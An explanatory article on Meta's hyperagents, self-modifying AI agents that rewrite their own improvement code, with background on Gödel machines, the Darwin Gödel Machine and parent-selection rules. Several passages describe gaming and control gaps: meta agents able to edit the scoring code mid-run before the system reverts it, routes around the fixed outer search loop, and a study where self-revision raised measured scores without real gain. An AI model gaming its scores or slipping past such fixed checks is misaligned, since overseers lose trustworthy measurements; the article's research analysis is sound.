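# Hyperagents: Meta's AI agents that rewrite their own method of improvement

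## What hyperagents are and the limit they were built to remove

Hyperagents are AI programs with two parts. One part solves an assigned task, such as judging a research paper, and the other part rewrites the whole program, itself included. The program is meant to improve both at its task and at finding further improvements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues introduced the term in *Hyperagents* (2026) and tried the design in four areas: writing code, predicting whether conferences accept papers, designing reward functions for a simulated robot, and grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

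The paper has eight authors, who work at Meta, the University of British Columbia, the University of Edinburgh, New York University and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute. Jenny Zhang led the conception of the study, ran the experiments and wrote the manuscript. Zhang and colleagues submitted the first version to the preprint server arXiv on 19 March 2026 and the second on 3 November 2026. The code and experiment logs are public.

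In earlier self-improving programs, people had written at least part of the procedure that produces the improvements, and the program could not change that part. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a procedure limits how fast a system can improve, however good the rest of the system becomes.

### Two things one can change in an agent

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on a great deal of data, that other programs can call. It takes in text and returns text. Its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, store what it has learned. An agent is a program that calls such a model, usually many times, and lets it use tools. For example, a coding agent sends the model a description of a bug and a list of available commands. The model replies with a command, and the agent runs it and sends back the output. This repeats until the model outputs a fix.

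The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* uses the word "scaffold" for everything in an agent apart from the model: the prompts (written instructions to the model), the memory, the tools and the logic that determines what happens next. An agent can therefore be improved by retraining the model, which changes its weights, or by editing the scaffold, which is ordinary code and text. Editing the scaffold takes fewer resources than retraining, and a foundation model can write the edits itself.

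Hyperagents, like the system they grew out of, change only the scaffold, which is the code around the model, and leave the model's weights as they were. The model does all of the reasoning, but the scaffold can make a large difference to what it achieves. An edit might have the model write several solutions instead of one and pick the best, or replace an editing tool that rewrites whole files with one that changes a few lines. Such edits can also help models other than the one used to develop them. In one experiment from 2025, a program improved its scaffold while running on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When researchers switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19.0% of a set of programming tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the improved one.

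### The Gödel machine

The idea of a program that can rewrite all of its own software is much older than foundation models. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a theoretical machine that does this, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-referential statements inspired it.

The machine starts out with two pieces of software. One is a problem solver, which can be quite mediocre. The other is a proof searcher, which reasons from a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and the goal. The goal takes the form of a utility function $u$, typically the total reward the machine can expect between now and the end of its life:

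$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at step $\tau$, and $T$ the last step. The symbol $E_{\mu}$ stands for an average over the ways the environment might respond.

The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs about them. It runs a candidate only after proving that switching to it now gives a higher $u$ than leaving the software alone.

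In that comparison, the value of leaving the software alone includes any better rewrites the machine might find later, because the search continues. A candidate that passes is therefore better than anything the current searcher could expect to find by continuing. Schmidhuber concludes that the switch is globally optimal, given the utility function and provided the axioms are consistent. The same argument covers changes to the searcher, because the proof has to account for how a rewrite affects the way the machine makes all its later rewrites.

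Some rewrites would be easy to justify in this way. Schmidhuber gives the example of a change that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. The machine can show that the change saves more time than it takes without working out its exact utility. Most of the edits that matter for a modern agent are very different. For example, nobody has axioms from which to prove that a foundation model will fix more bugs if the scaffold tells it to write tests first.

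Schmidhuber acknowledged that even a machine with unlimited resources must pass over some improvements because it cannot prove their value. Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A real machine, with limited time and memory, must pass over many more improvements. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's account of the system described next, calls the demand for proof impractical.

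The obvious alternative is to make a change and see what happens. Schmidhuber and his collaborators had done this in the 1990s with the success-story algorithm, which let a learner modify itself and later undid any modification that was not followed by a higher rate of reward. The algorithm ran in practice, but Schmidhuber considered it much weaker in theory than the Gödel machine because it measures the effects of past changes and cannot show that a change is the best one available.

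### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In May 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia presented the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). It keeps the self-rewriting program but drops the proof. Jenny Zhang was joint first author of the DGM paper, and Clune, a senior author, also co-wrote the hyperagents paper. The DGM paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, according to *Zhang, Jenny*, ML Anthology's list of Zhang's publications.

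The DGM begins with a single coding agent. It measures that agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic tests, and stores the agent with its score in an archive. Then it repeats the following cycle:

1. The system draws a parent from the archive. Good scores improve the odds, but any stored version can come up.
2. A foundation model reads a record of the parent's attempt at a benchmark task and proposes one improvement to the agent.
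3. The parent receives this proposal together with a copy of its own code, and edits the code. The result is a new agent, the child.
4. The system tests the child on a handful of tasks, and on more of them if it does well enough.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even when that score is lower than its parent's.

Bad edits are common, but in this scheme they waste some computing time and do little other harm. On SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports on the code-sharing site GitHub, only 51.3% of the agents the DGM generated still had the basic ability to edit code.

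After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks used for testing, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent. Sakana AI reports a rise from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages. The DGM's changes to itself included better tools for viewing and editing files, a step that checks a repair before submitting it, and a routine that produces several solutions and ranks them.

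These results come from an earlier generation of models, so the percentages themselves matter less now than the comparisons between runs. In one comparison run, the initial agent made every edit, and improved versions went into the archive but never did any rewriting themselves. This run reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, a gain of 19 points, compared with 30 for the full DGM. The other 11 points came with letting improved agents do the editing. The share of children that could still edit code was 32.5% with the unchanging editor and 51.3% in the full system. The improved agents therefore seem to have been better at modifying agents, though most of the gain did not depend on this.

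### The step that people wrote

The DGM stops being self-modifying at the second step of the cycle, the proposal. Zhang and colleagues reprint the prompt for this step. The foundation model receives the agent's code, the log of its work on one GitHub issue, the text of the issue, the agent's repair, the official tests and their results. It must "identify ONE detailed plan that would improve the agent's coding ability", and the plan must be general, so a tool that would help with only one issue or one software project does not qualify.

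The reply must have five entries in a fixed format. The model first summarises how the agent approached the task and where it had problems. It then lists possible improvements, picks one with a high expected impact, and suggests how to build it, if possible by altering an existing tool. The last entry restates the proposal as a GitHub issue that a software engineer could implement.

That last entry is well designed because it turns self-modification into the same kind of task the benchmark scores. The parent agent has been resolving GitHub issues, and now it gets another one, this time for its own code.

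In the paper's pseudocode the two steps look roughly like this, with $a$ for the parent and $a'$ for the child:

$$instr = \text{InstrGen}(a), \qquad a' = a.\text{Modify}(a, instr)$$

Modify is part of the agent $a$, so it can change from one generation to the next. InstrGen is outside every agent in the archive. Researchers wrote it once, so version 80 gets its instructions from the same prompt as version 1.

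The fixed mechanism leaves fairly wide room for improvement. Its prompt lets the model decide what to change, and the DGM more than doubled its scores under it. But the prompt does fix how the agent looks for improvements. Each diagnosis examines one task and yields one proposal, always about coding ability. No version of the agent can rearrange this step, even if it would be wiser to compare failures across twenty tasks or review which earlier proposals had worked. In that sense, The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, a news report on the paper, is right that a system of this kind "can never outgrow the boundaries" of its fixed mechanism.

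### Why coding is a special case

The prompt's focus on coding did no harm while the DGM worked on coding, because the same agent solves the benchmark tasks and rewrites its own code. If an edit gives it a tool for replacing a single line in a file, the agent will make fewer mistakes both on the benchmark and the next time it edits itself. The benchmark score is therefore also a rough measure of skill at self-modification, so a system that favours high scorers will tend to favour good self-modifiers.

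Zhang and colleagues call this match between the two skills "alignment". In AI research, the word is much better known as the term for making AI systems pursue what people intend. A DGM whose two skills match could still lack that kind of alignment entirely.

The match between skill at the task and skill at self-modification does not hold outside coding. In the paper's example, an agent that learns to write better poems does not get better at rewriting software by doing so, and there is no reason to expect its next self-modification to be better than its last. Such tasks also require two agents instead of one: a task agent, which writes the poems and receives the score, and a meta agent, which edits the code to produce new versions. The score measures the task agent's work and gives almost no information about the meta agent. If a new prompt produces better poems, the version containing it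 rises in the archive whether its meta agent is good or bad.

There is evidence that the match is loose even within coding. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch between the benchmark performance of coding agents that edit their own code and their potential for self-improvement. Some ancestors of the DGM's best agent also scored worse than their parents but still led to important advances. The assumption behind the DGM is better read as a tendency that holds often enough to be useful in coding, the only area where there is a reason to expect it.

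Zhang and colleagues adapted the DGM to other areas by hand for comparison and called the variant DGM-custom. They replaced the GitHub issue and its tests in the prompt with a description of the new task and a report on the results, and asked for improvements to the coding agent or the task agent. The original DGM had a median test score of zero on both paper review and robot reward design, and rewriting the prompt helped considerably. But a person again had to improve the improvement procedure, and the new prompt was as fixed as the old one.

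### Why adding a level does not help

If nothing improves the meta agent, one could add a meta-meta agent to improve it. For example, if the task agent grades papers, the meta agent rewrites the task agent, and the meta-meta agent rewrites the meta agent whenever its edits work poorly.

This moves the problem without solving it, because nothing improves the meta-meta agent. A fourth level could improve the third, and a fifth the fourth, and each may well be useful in practice. But however many levels there are, a person still has to write the top one, and it stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an infinite regress.

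A hyperagent combines the task agent and the meta agent in a single program. The meta agent can edit any part of that program, including the code that makes the edits, so it doesn't need another meta agent above it to improve it. The paper calls this metacognitive self-modification.

Schmidhuber dealt with the same regress in much the same way in 2003. When asked what would handle the meta-meta level of a Gödel machine, he answered that all the levels are "collapsed into one", because a proof that a rewrite is good has to cover every later rewrite that depends on it. Hyperagents also collapse the levels, but without such a proof. A meta agent can make a change that helps the current task agent but damages its own ability to make later changes, and the damage can be detected only by running the descendants.

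A hyperagent still has fixed parts. In the main experiments, it could not change the foundation model, the task data, how agents were scored, the number of iterations or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that every system has some fixed parts, at least its hardware and objective, but they claim that a hyperagent can change much more of itself than earlier systems could.

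With an editable meta agent, the system can learn to improve itself on tasks other than coding. On those tasks, though, the score no longer reflects skill at self-modification the way the DGM's coding score did. A hyperagent working on paper review is scored only on how well it reviews papers, so an edit that improves only its meta agent has no effect on scores until a later version reviews papers better because of it.

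## One program that does the task and rewrites itself

Every run starts from the same small hyperagent. Zhang and colleagues kept both of its parts simple because a more elaborate starting program might have narrowed the range of improvements the system tried.

### The starting program

The task agent calls a foundation model once and returns its answer. The prompt begins "You are an agent", includes all the task's data, and specifies a reply in JSON, a text format for labelled data, with a single field called "response". The program passes the contents of that field to the scoring code, or the word "None" if it can't find the field. In the released code, as shown in documentation hosted on Mintlify, the task agent has no tools and uses the same prompt in every task area.

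The agent therefore starts without any instructions on how to review a paper or train a robot. In paper review, the model reads the full text of a paper, but its replies are not in the format the scoring code expects, so the agent scores zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the interface, so the model may still be able to judge papers.

The meta agent's prompt is a single sentence: "Modify any part of the codebase at", followed by the location of the code. It does not mention the task, the scores or what would count as an improvement. Unlike the task agent, the meta agent has two tools. One is a shell, which runs terminal commands but has no internet access. The other is a file editor, which can display and create files, insert lines, replace passages and undo the last edit. In the code on Mintlify, the foundation model can make up to 40 tool calls.

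The program gives the meta agent three pieces of information: where the code is, where the earlier agents and their results are, and how many iterations remain. The starting meta agent puts only the location of the code into its prompt and doesn't use the other two. A comment in the file describes them, so a model that opens the file can learn that they exist. Some later versions of the meta agent used both.

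The part of a hyperagent that does the task and the part that edits the program can also call different models. Outside the coding experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet made the edits. In paper review, it edited the program to improve judgements made by OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's o4-mini graded the mathematics, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also wrote the robot's reward functions.

### From parent to child

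Once the system has chosen a parent, it produces a child in six steps. The documentation of the loop on Mintlify describes them roughly as follows:

1. The system starts a fresh container, an isolated environment for running programs, with a copy of the original code inside.
2. It applies the parent's patches in order. A patch is a list of lines to add and remove, and together these patches turn the original code into the parent's code.
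3. It runs the parent's meta agent for up to six hours. The foundation model reads files, runs commands and makes edits.
4. It undoes any edits to the folder that contains the scoring code and saves the remaining changes as a new patch.
5. It checks that Python can load both the task agent and the meta agent.
6. It scores the new task agent and cleans out the container.

The child consists of the parent's patches plus one more. Zhang and colleagues estimate that self-modification uses about 33 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) over 100 iterations, or roughly 330,000 per iteration, not counting scoring.

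The check in step 5 catches errors that stop the meta agent's file from loading, but a meta agent that loads and then makes only useless edits will still pass. Paper-review scores, unlike the DGM's coding scores, do not measure editing ability, so the system tests how well a child edits only when it picks that child as a parent.

### Where the self-reference occurs

Take an invented example. Version 0 is the starting program, and its task is to predict whether a conference accepted a paper.

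The system runs version 0's meta agent. The model looks through the code and makes two changes. It adds a line to the task agent's prompt requiring the answer to be either "accept" or "reject". It also adds code to the meta agent's file that opens the folder of past results, finds ten wrong predictions and puts them into the meta agent's prompt. The edited program is version 1.

Version 1 gets 55 of 100 papers right because the scoring code can now read its answers. The change to the meta agent did not affect this score, since the new code has not run yet. The process that made the edits loaded the old file at the start and used it throughout.

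Now suppose the system picks version 1 as a parent and runs version 1's meta agent. This time the prompt contains ten wrong predictions, and in eight of them the task agent accepted a paper that the conference had rejected. The model adds stricter grounds for rejection to the task agent's prompt. It also edits the meta agent again, so that its future prompts include the share of papers the task agent accepted. This is version 2, which gets 61 papers right.

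The system is self-referential because the meta agent edits its own file. It edited that file while making version 1, and the edited file then ran as the meta agent that made version 2, changing itself again.

Zhang and colleagues write this step as

$$a' = a.\text{Modify}(a, \mathcal{A})$$

with $\mathcal{A}$ for the archive. The parent $a$ appears twice, as the editor and as the code to edit. Where the DGM had an instruction from its fixed prompt, a hyperagent has access to the archive, and its own meta agent has to work out what to change.

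To see whether it matters who does the editing, Zhang and colleagues ran a baseline in which the original meta agent makes every edit:

$$a' = a^0.\text{Modify}(a, \mathcal{A})$$

$a^0$ is the starting hyperagent. The baseline follows Automated Design of Agentic Systems, an earlier method in which a fixed meta agent writes new agents.

In the invented example, version 0's meta agent would then edit version 1 as well. Version 2 would inherit the improved task prompt and the code that collects wrong predictions, but that code would never run, and the model would again receive the one-sentence prompt. The model might still discover that the agent accepts too many papers, because it can open the results through the shell, but it would have to do so without being prompted in every iteration. In the full system, a version that has learned to check the results can pass this on to its descendants.

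### What a hyperagent can and cannot edit

The table sorts the parts of the system by whether an edit to them can take effect. The examples are illustrations.

| Part | Editable? | Example of an edit, or what keeps the part fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes | Add criteria for rejecting a paper |
| Parsing of the model's replies | Yes | Treat "Reject." and "reject" as the same answer |
| Tools | Yes | Give the task agent a shell |
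| Memory and logs | Yes | Keep notes for later iterations |
| Control flow and error handling | Yes | Try again after a failed call |
| Number of model calls | Yes | Ask five times and take the majority answer |
| Foundation model | No | The system supplies the model |
| Scoring code | No | The system discards edits to it |
| Task data and number of iterations | No | People set them before the run |
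| Parent selection | No, in the main runs | The loop outside the container chooses |

The meta agent can open the scoring code and even change it while working, but the system undoes those changes before it saves the patch. The overview on Mintlify also describes a second filter that removes them from patches. Zhang and colleagues kept the scoring code fixed partly for safety and partly so that they could compare scores across runs.

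It is unclear whether the code keeps the model fixed. Zhang and colleagues list the model among the fixed parts, but the documentation suggests that a meta agent could switch the task agent to a different model. The edits the researchers published for their best paper-review agent still call the model that the system supplied, so there is no sign that this agent improved by switching to a stronger one.

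The limit on iterations does not limit computing. A task agent that calls the model five times for each paper uses about five times as much computing, but the run still counts as one iteration. Only the time limits restrict how much computing an iteration can use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare methods using equal amounts of computing.

A meta agent could also get around part of the fixed search procedure. Within a single iteration, it could generate many variants, test them by a method of its own and choose one to submit. Zhang and colleagues mention this possibility, which would put one evolutionary search inside another. The outer loop would still choose which version to modify next, but much of the searching would happen where the hyperagent can edit the rules. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues made that choice, called parent selection, editable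 too.

### Could it learn any computable task?

Zhang and colleagues write that hyperagents can in principle improve themselves on "any computable task", because they consist of Python code and can edit all of it. Python is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation a computer can carry out, given enough time and memory. So if some program solves the task, a hyperagent could turn itself into that program.

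This is correct, but it barely distinguishes hyperagents from other systems. The baseline with the unchanging meta agent can also write any Python program, and so could a random character generator given enough time. The argument concerns only which programs a hyperagent could write. Whether it writes a good one within 100 iterations depends on what the foundation model tends to propose and on whether the scores guide the search in a useful direction.

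Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, works out what self-editing can add in principle. The theory covers tasks with yes-or-no answers. Such a task is a set $D$ of natural numbers, in which each number stands for a question whose answer is yes. The agent can consult some source of information $A$, for example a database. The tasks that programs can solve with its help form the class

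$$\mathcal{C}(A) = \{D : D \leq_T A\}$$

The expression $D \leq_T A$ means that some program with access to $A$ always stops and gives the right answer to every question in the task.

Lu then describes the agent by its complete state $s$, which includes the part that solves tasks, the memory, the tests and the part that makes improvements. Each revision turns one state into the next:

$$s_{t+1} = T^{A}(s_t)$$

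A revision can change anything in the state, including the improver, but carrying out any number of revisions is still a computation. One ordinary program with access to $A$ could therefore simulate the agent's entire history and reach the same final answer, so any task the self-revising agent solves was already in $\mathcal{C}(A)$.

An agent cannot, for example, solve the halting problem for programs with access to $A$ by editing itself. That problem is to determine, for every such program, whether it will ever stop. Adding meta-levels does not change this, and neither does calling a foundation model. If the model's output is deterministic and each query has a time limit, an ordinary program can reproduce everything the model does, so the class stays the same.

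None of this limits practical improvement. $\mathcal{C}(A)$ includes both programs that take a second and programs that take a thousand years, and that difference in speed is most of what people want from a better agent. Lu gives the example of an agent that stores the answers to more and more questions so that it can look them up. It can answer more questions quickly, but the class of tasks it could solve in principle doesn't grow.

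The theory also explains why the existence of a good program means little by itself. For any yes-or-no question, either "print yes" or "print no" is a correct program, and the whole difficulty is in choosing between them. Similarly, a Python program could judge any hundred papers perfectly by listing the hundred correct decisions, but that is not evidence that a hyperagent will become good at reviewing.

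Lu also ran a small experiment on artificial yes-or-no rules, in which a learner had to identify a hidden rule by asking a teacher questions. A program chose the order of the questions, and in one condition the system could revise that program. Halfway through, the most common kind of question changed. Lu measured the share of the material the learner could answer with certainty, averaged over the stages before it knew the whole rule. In the larger version of the test, this share after the change was 49.7% when the system could revise the program and 9.4% when the program could not be revised.

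Revision clearly helped, but a simple fixed rule that picked the most informative question from the current sample did better, reaching 53.2% in about a ninth of the time. Before the change, the system had also accepted revisions that raised its measured score without raising true coverage. The test is tiny and artificial, so it can't predict how hyperagents will perform, but it shows that a system can accept edits to its own procedure that bring no real gain, and that even useful self-revision can do worse than a decent method written by a person.

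A hyperagent also needs scores that distinguish between its early attempts. In paper review and mathematics grading, Zhang and colleagues first tested each agent on ten tasks and continued the evaluation only if it got at least one right. The initial agent scores zero on paper review, but one edit to its prompt can be enough to raise the score. On a harder task, even a computable one, every version might score zero for the whole run, so the system couldn't use the scores to choose between them.

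### Other ways to change the improver

A hyperagent's edits take effect only in the child. According to Zhou's *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Gödel Agent, which Yin and colleagues published in 2025, instead modifies its code while it is running. An edit can therefore affect what the same agent does next. The part it can edit is mainly the code that decides what it does at each step.

Zhou places hyperagents in the same group and argues that such systems mainly change the agent's decision procedure, which would leave the rest of the scaffold largely untested. That description seems too narrow for hyperagents, which can edit their tools, memory, error handling and the organisation of model calls.

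Zhou's own system, Hierarchical Self-Improvement, returns to the hierarchy of agents that hyperagents were supposed to replace. It has three levels that all use the same unchanging model. The bottom level is a harness, another word for the scaffold, which carries out the task. The middle level, an evolver, rewrites the harness. The top level, a meta-evolver, rewrites the evolver's strategy, but nothing can rewrite the code that runs the meta-evolver.

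If a hyperagent damages its own meta agent, the damaged version makes the next edit to that line of descent. Zhou's system has a fixed top level, the meta-evolver, which stays intact after a bad change to the evolver's strategy and can try to repair the strategy. The drawback is that people again have to write the top level.

Zhou's system can change more of itself than the hyperagents in the main experiments could in at least one respect. Its editable strategy includes how to choose an earlier version to build on, which was fixed in those experiments. The strategy also includes which candidates to keep and which version to submit at the end.

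Zhou tested the system on BALROG, a benchmark of text-based games, with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview. Zhou turned the model's reasoning mode off during play and on during rewriting, so that gains in play would come from the harness. In BabyAI, progress was 39.3 percentage points higher with the final harness than with the initial one. The gains were 33 points in Crafter, 25 in TextWorld and 15 in MiniHack. On two groups of puzzles from BabaIsAI, the best scores on tasks not used in the evolution were 0.98 and 1.00 out of 1.

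These gains are large, but they are measured from the initial harness to the final one, so they don't show how much came from rewriting the evolver. An evolver that never changed might have produced much of the same improvement. Isolating the effect of the rewriting requires a comparison like the one between $a.\text{Modify}$ and $a^0.\text{Modify}$.

The system made no progress on NLE, which uses the dungeon game NetHack. Zhou attributes this to the game being beyond the model's ability and to scores that carried too little information to guide the rewriting. Playing NetHack is a computable task, and the system could rewrite both its harness and its strategy for improving the harness, but this didn't help because the model couldn't play well enough to produce useful feedback.

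## The archive of earlier versions and the choice of which to modify

In the main experiments, hyperagents do not control the outer loop, the program that tests each new version, stores it and chooses which version to modify next. This loop comes almost unchanged from the DGM.

The loop scores the initial hyperagent and puts it into the archive. In each iteration, it draws parents at random, with better odds for some versions than others, and has each parent make a child. It then scores the children and stores every one that runs, even one that scores below its parent, and it never removes a version from the archive. Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 iterations in coding and for 100 when the hyperagents worked on paper review and robot reward design together.

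### Why the loop keeps weaker versions

Keeping an archive of earlier versions is more complicated than keeping and modifying only the best one, but it allows for improvements that take two edits, where the first edit alone makes things worse. Suppose a hyperagent replaces a short reviewing prompt with a long checklist, and accuracy drops because the agent has no rule yet for turning the checklist into a decision. A later edit adds the rule, and accuracy rises above the old best. A system that kept only its best version would have deleted the checklist before the second edit.

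*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two drops in score, at iterations 4 and 56, in the ancestry of the DGM's best agent on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with hyperagents in paper review, robot reward design and mathematics grading, where many of the lines leading to the best agent pass through versions with lower scores.

Some of these drops are probably noise. If an agent's true accuracy is 60%, its score on 100 papers will typically be off by about five points in either direction, so a child can score below its parent without being any worse. The archive helps here too, because one unlucky test doesn't eliminate a good version. But tracing a winner's ancestors can show only that weak versions sometimes lead to strong ones, not how often they do. Runs without an archive made little progress, but they always continued from the newest version,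 even if it was bad, so they don't show how the archive compares with always modifying the best version.

Later versions can also read the archive. In one mathematics run, the best grader was only about five code edits from the starting agent. According to Zhang and colleagues, those edits drew on insights and tools from earlier generations. A branch that never produces a good agent can therefore still be useful if a meta agent elsewhere in the archive reads its results.

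### A small test before the full one

Testing uses more tokens than editing in some task areas. One self-modification uses roughly 330,000 tokens, while a full test on 100 papers uses about 500,000 and a full coding test about 890,000. As in the DGM, the loop therefore runs a small test on every child first, and runs the rest only if the child passes.

| Task area | Small test | Condition for continuing | Full test |
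|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 tasks | More than 40% solved | 60 tasks |
| Paper review | 10 papers | At least one correct decision | 100 papers |
| Robot reward design | 3 attempts | At least one scores above zero | 6 attempts |
| Mathematics grading | 10 solutions | At least one correct grade | 100 solutions |

If a child fails the small test, the loop counts all the remaining tasks as failures. A coding agent must solve at least five of its first ten tasks to be tested on the other fifty, so one that solves four scores 4 out of 60, or about 0.07.

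The coding condition is strict. If the ten tasks were as hard as the rest, an agent able to solve a third of all tasks would pass only about one time in five. When it failed, it would stay in the archive, but with a score far below its ability. The paper review condition is much more lenient. An agent that guessed at random would get all ten papers wrong about once in a thousand tries, so the agents that fail are mostly those whose answers the scoring code can't read.

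When a run covers two task areas, failing the small test in either one stops the full test in both. An agent that judges papers well but can't write a single working reward function gets a very low score in both areas. Skipping the full tests saves computing, but a bug in one area can hide an advance in the other.

The score used to choose parents comes from a separate validation set when the task area has one, as paper review and mathematics grading do. Hyperagents can study their results on the training tasks, so an agent could score high there just by adapting to those examples. Coding and robot reward design have no validation set, so the loop uses training scores. When a run covers two task areas, the loop averages their scores.

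### The formula for choosing a parent

The loop gives every version in the archive a weight that depends on its score and on how many children it already has. It starts by taking the mean of the three highest scores as a midpoint, $\alpha_{mid}$. It then converts the score $\alpha_i$ of each version $i$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - \alpha_{mid})}}$$

A version exactly at the midpoint gets 0.5. One that scores 0.1 higher gets 0.73, and one that scores 0.3 lower gets 0.05. The other factor shrinks with $n_i$, the number of working children the version has produced:

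$$h_i = \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

The probability of drawing a version is its share of the total weight:

$$p_i = \frac{s_i h_i}{\sum_j s_j h_j}$$

Take an archive of four versions. The three best scores are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, so the midpoint is 0.55.

| Version | Score | Children | $s$ | $h$ | $s \times h$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.124 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.55 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.32 |
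| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.378 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.20 | 0 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.029 | 0.04 |

C is the most likely parent, although it has only the third-best score. On scores alone, A would be the most likely, at 0.41, but the loop has already tried A four times and has not yet tried C. Suppose the loop now draws C, and C produces a child that scores only 0.10. C's weight halves, and B becomes the most likely parent at 0.41, ahead of C at 0.31 and A at 0.21.

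Because every version always has some chance of being selected, a run that produces many weak agents will spend a lot of its time modifying them. D on its own gets 4% of the draws, but fifty versions like D would together get about two thirds of them.

The midpoint is the main change from the DGM, which kept it at 0.5 throughout. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), a reanalysis of the DGM's logs, gives the DGM's full rule. With a midpoint of 0.5, the formula barely separates scores well above that value. An agent at 0.90 gets only 1.03 times the weight of an agent at 0.80 with the same number of children. With a midpoint of 0.85, the ratio is 1.65, so the newer rule keeps favouring the better agents as the whole archive improves.

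The selection formula lowers a version's weight for each working child, whatever the child's score, so it doesn't favour hyperagents that "generate strong descendants", although Zhang and colleagues write that it does. Children that don't run leave the weight unchanged, so a high-scoring version whose meta agent keeps producing broken code remains as likely to be chosen as before.

### Letting the agents rewrite the rule

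In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues made parent selection part of the code that hyperagents can edit. These runs started by choosing parents uniformly at random. In each iteration, the newest version in the archive supplied the rule for choosing the next parent, and that parent could change the rule in its child. The comparison runs used either random choice throughout or the human-written rule. Each method had five runs on paper review and robot reward design. The table gives the median test score, averaged over the two areas. The initial agent scored 0.030.

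| Choice of parent | Median test score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Rule that agents could edit | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Rule that people wrote | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. With five runs per method, the researchers' test can reach significance only if one method wins every pairing, so it could easily miss a moderate real difference. The order of the medians suggests that the agents improved on random choice but fell short of the human-written rule, though so few runs can't support a firmer conclusion.

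Choosing the parent at random achieved about four fifths of the gain that the human-written rule did. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having an archive and a capable editor, and less from how the parent is chosen.

In every run, the agents soon replaced random choice with a version of the upper confidence bound rule, a standard method for deciding which of several uncertain options to try next. The usual illustration is a gambler facing a row of slot machines. If the gambler always plays the machine with the best average so far, a better machine may go unnoticed after one unlucky pull. The rule therefore adds a bonus to each machine's average, and the bonus is larger for machines with fewer pulls. In the agents' code, versions take the place of machines and children the place of pulls:

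$$\text{normalised score} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N + 1)}{n + 1}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of children a version has, $N$ is the total for the archive, and $c$ sets the weight of the bonus. Suppose the rule rescales the four scores from the earlier example so that A counts as 1 and D as 0. With $c = 1$, C ranks first at 2.09, ahead of B at 1.82 and A at 1.60. With $c = 0.2$, A ranks first at 1.12 and C drops to third at 1.02. Lowering $c$ can therefore shift the rule from favouring untried versions to repeatedly choosing the best one.

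Some later versions drew parents at random with odds that depended on their scores, and adjusted how strongly the scores counted as the run went on. Others added bonuses for diversity, for recent versions and for top scorers. Several runs increased $c$ by 40% when the scores in the archive had become too similar, which the agents treated as a sign that progress had stalled.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to this growing complexity and sensitivity. The design of the experiment may also have contributed. The newest version supplies the selection rule whether or not it is any good, so if the loop goes back to an old branch that still chooses at random, the next choice may be random again. A better selection rule, like an edit to the meta agent, also doesn't raise the score of the version that contains it.

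The upper confidence bound rule is a textbook method, and the model making the edits had very probably seen it in training. Agents wrote the rule within a few iterations of every run, which is better evidence that they recalled it than that they discovered it. They were inconsistent at the harder task of deciding when to use it and how to configure it.

*Organon* (2026), which describes agents for scientific discovery, gives examples of agents changing their selection rules to fix specific problems. In one run, six workers started before any of them had recorded a child, so a rule favouring the best untried parent sent five of seven attempts to the same parent, and none of the five improved it. The agent then rewrote the rule to count children still in progress and reserved 15% of the choices for versions outside the top four. In another run, an agent introduced a bonus for unusual candidates,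 saw that the bonus was wasting attempts while only the leading line was still improving, and replaced it with extra weight for the leader. The two runs needed nearly opposite corrections, which is a reason to want an editable rule even if a good fixed one does better on average.

### Judging a parent by its descendants

A good parent is one whose descendants do well, and its own score is only indirect evidence of that. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a system that improves coding agents, chooses parents by their descendants' results instead. The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, whose term "clade" means an ancestor and all its descendants.

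Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity as the score that the best agent in its clade can be expected to reach by the end of the search. Nobody can know this in advance, so the system estimates it from the tests that the clade has taken so far:

$$\widehat{CMP}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade of } a}{\text{tests passed} + \text{tests failed in the clade of } a}$$

In a hypothetical example, agents P and Q each have two children. P passes 12 of 20 tests and its children pass 3 and 5, so the estimate for P, which pools all three results, is 20 out of 60, or 0.33. Q passes 9 of 20 and its children pass 12 and 15, so its estimate is 0.60. The hyperagents' rule would favour P, because P has the higher score of its own and both have the same number of children, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour Q for its higher estimate.

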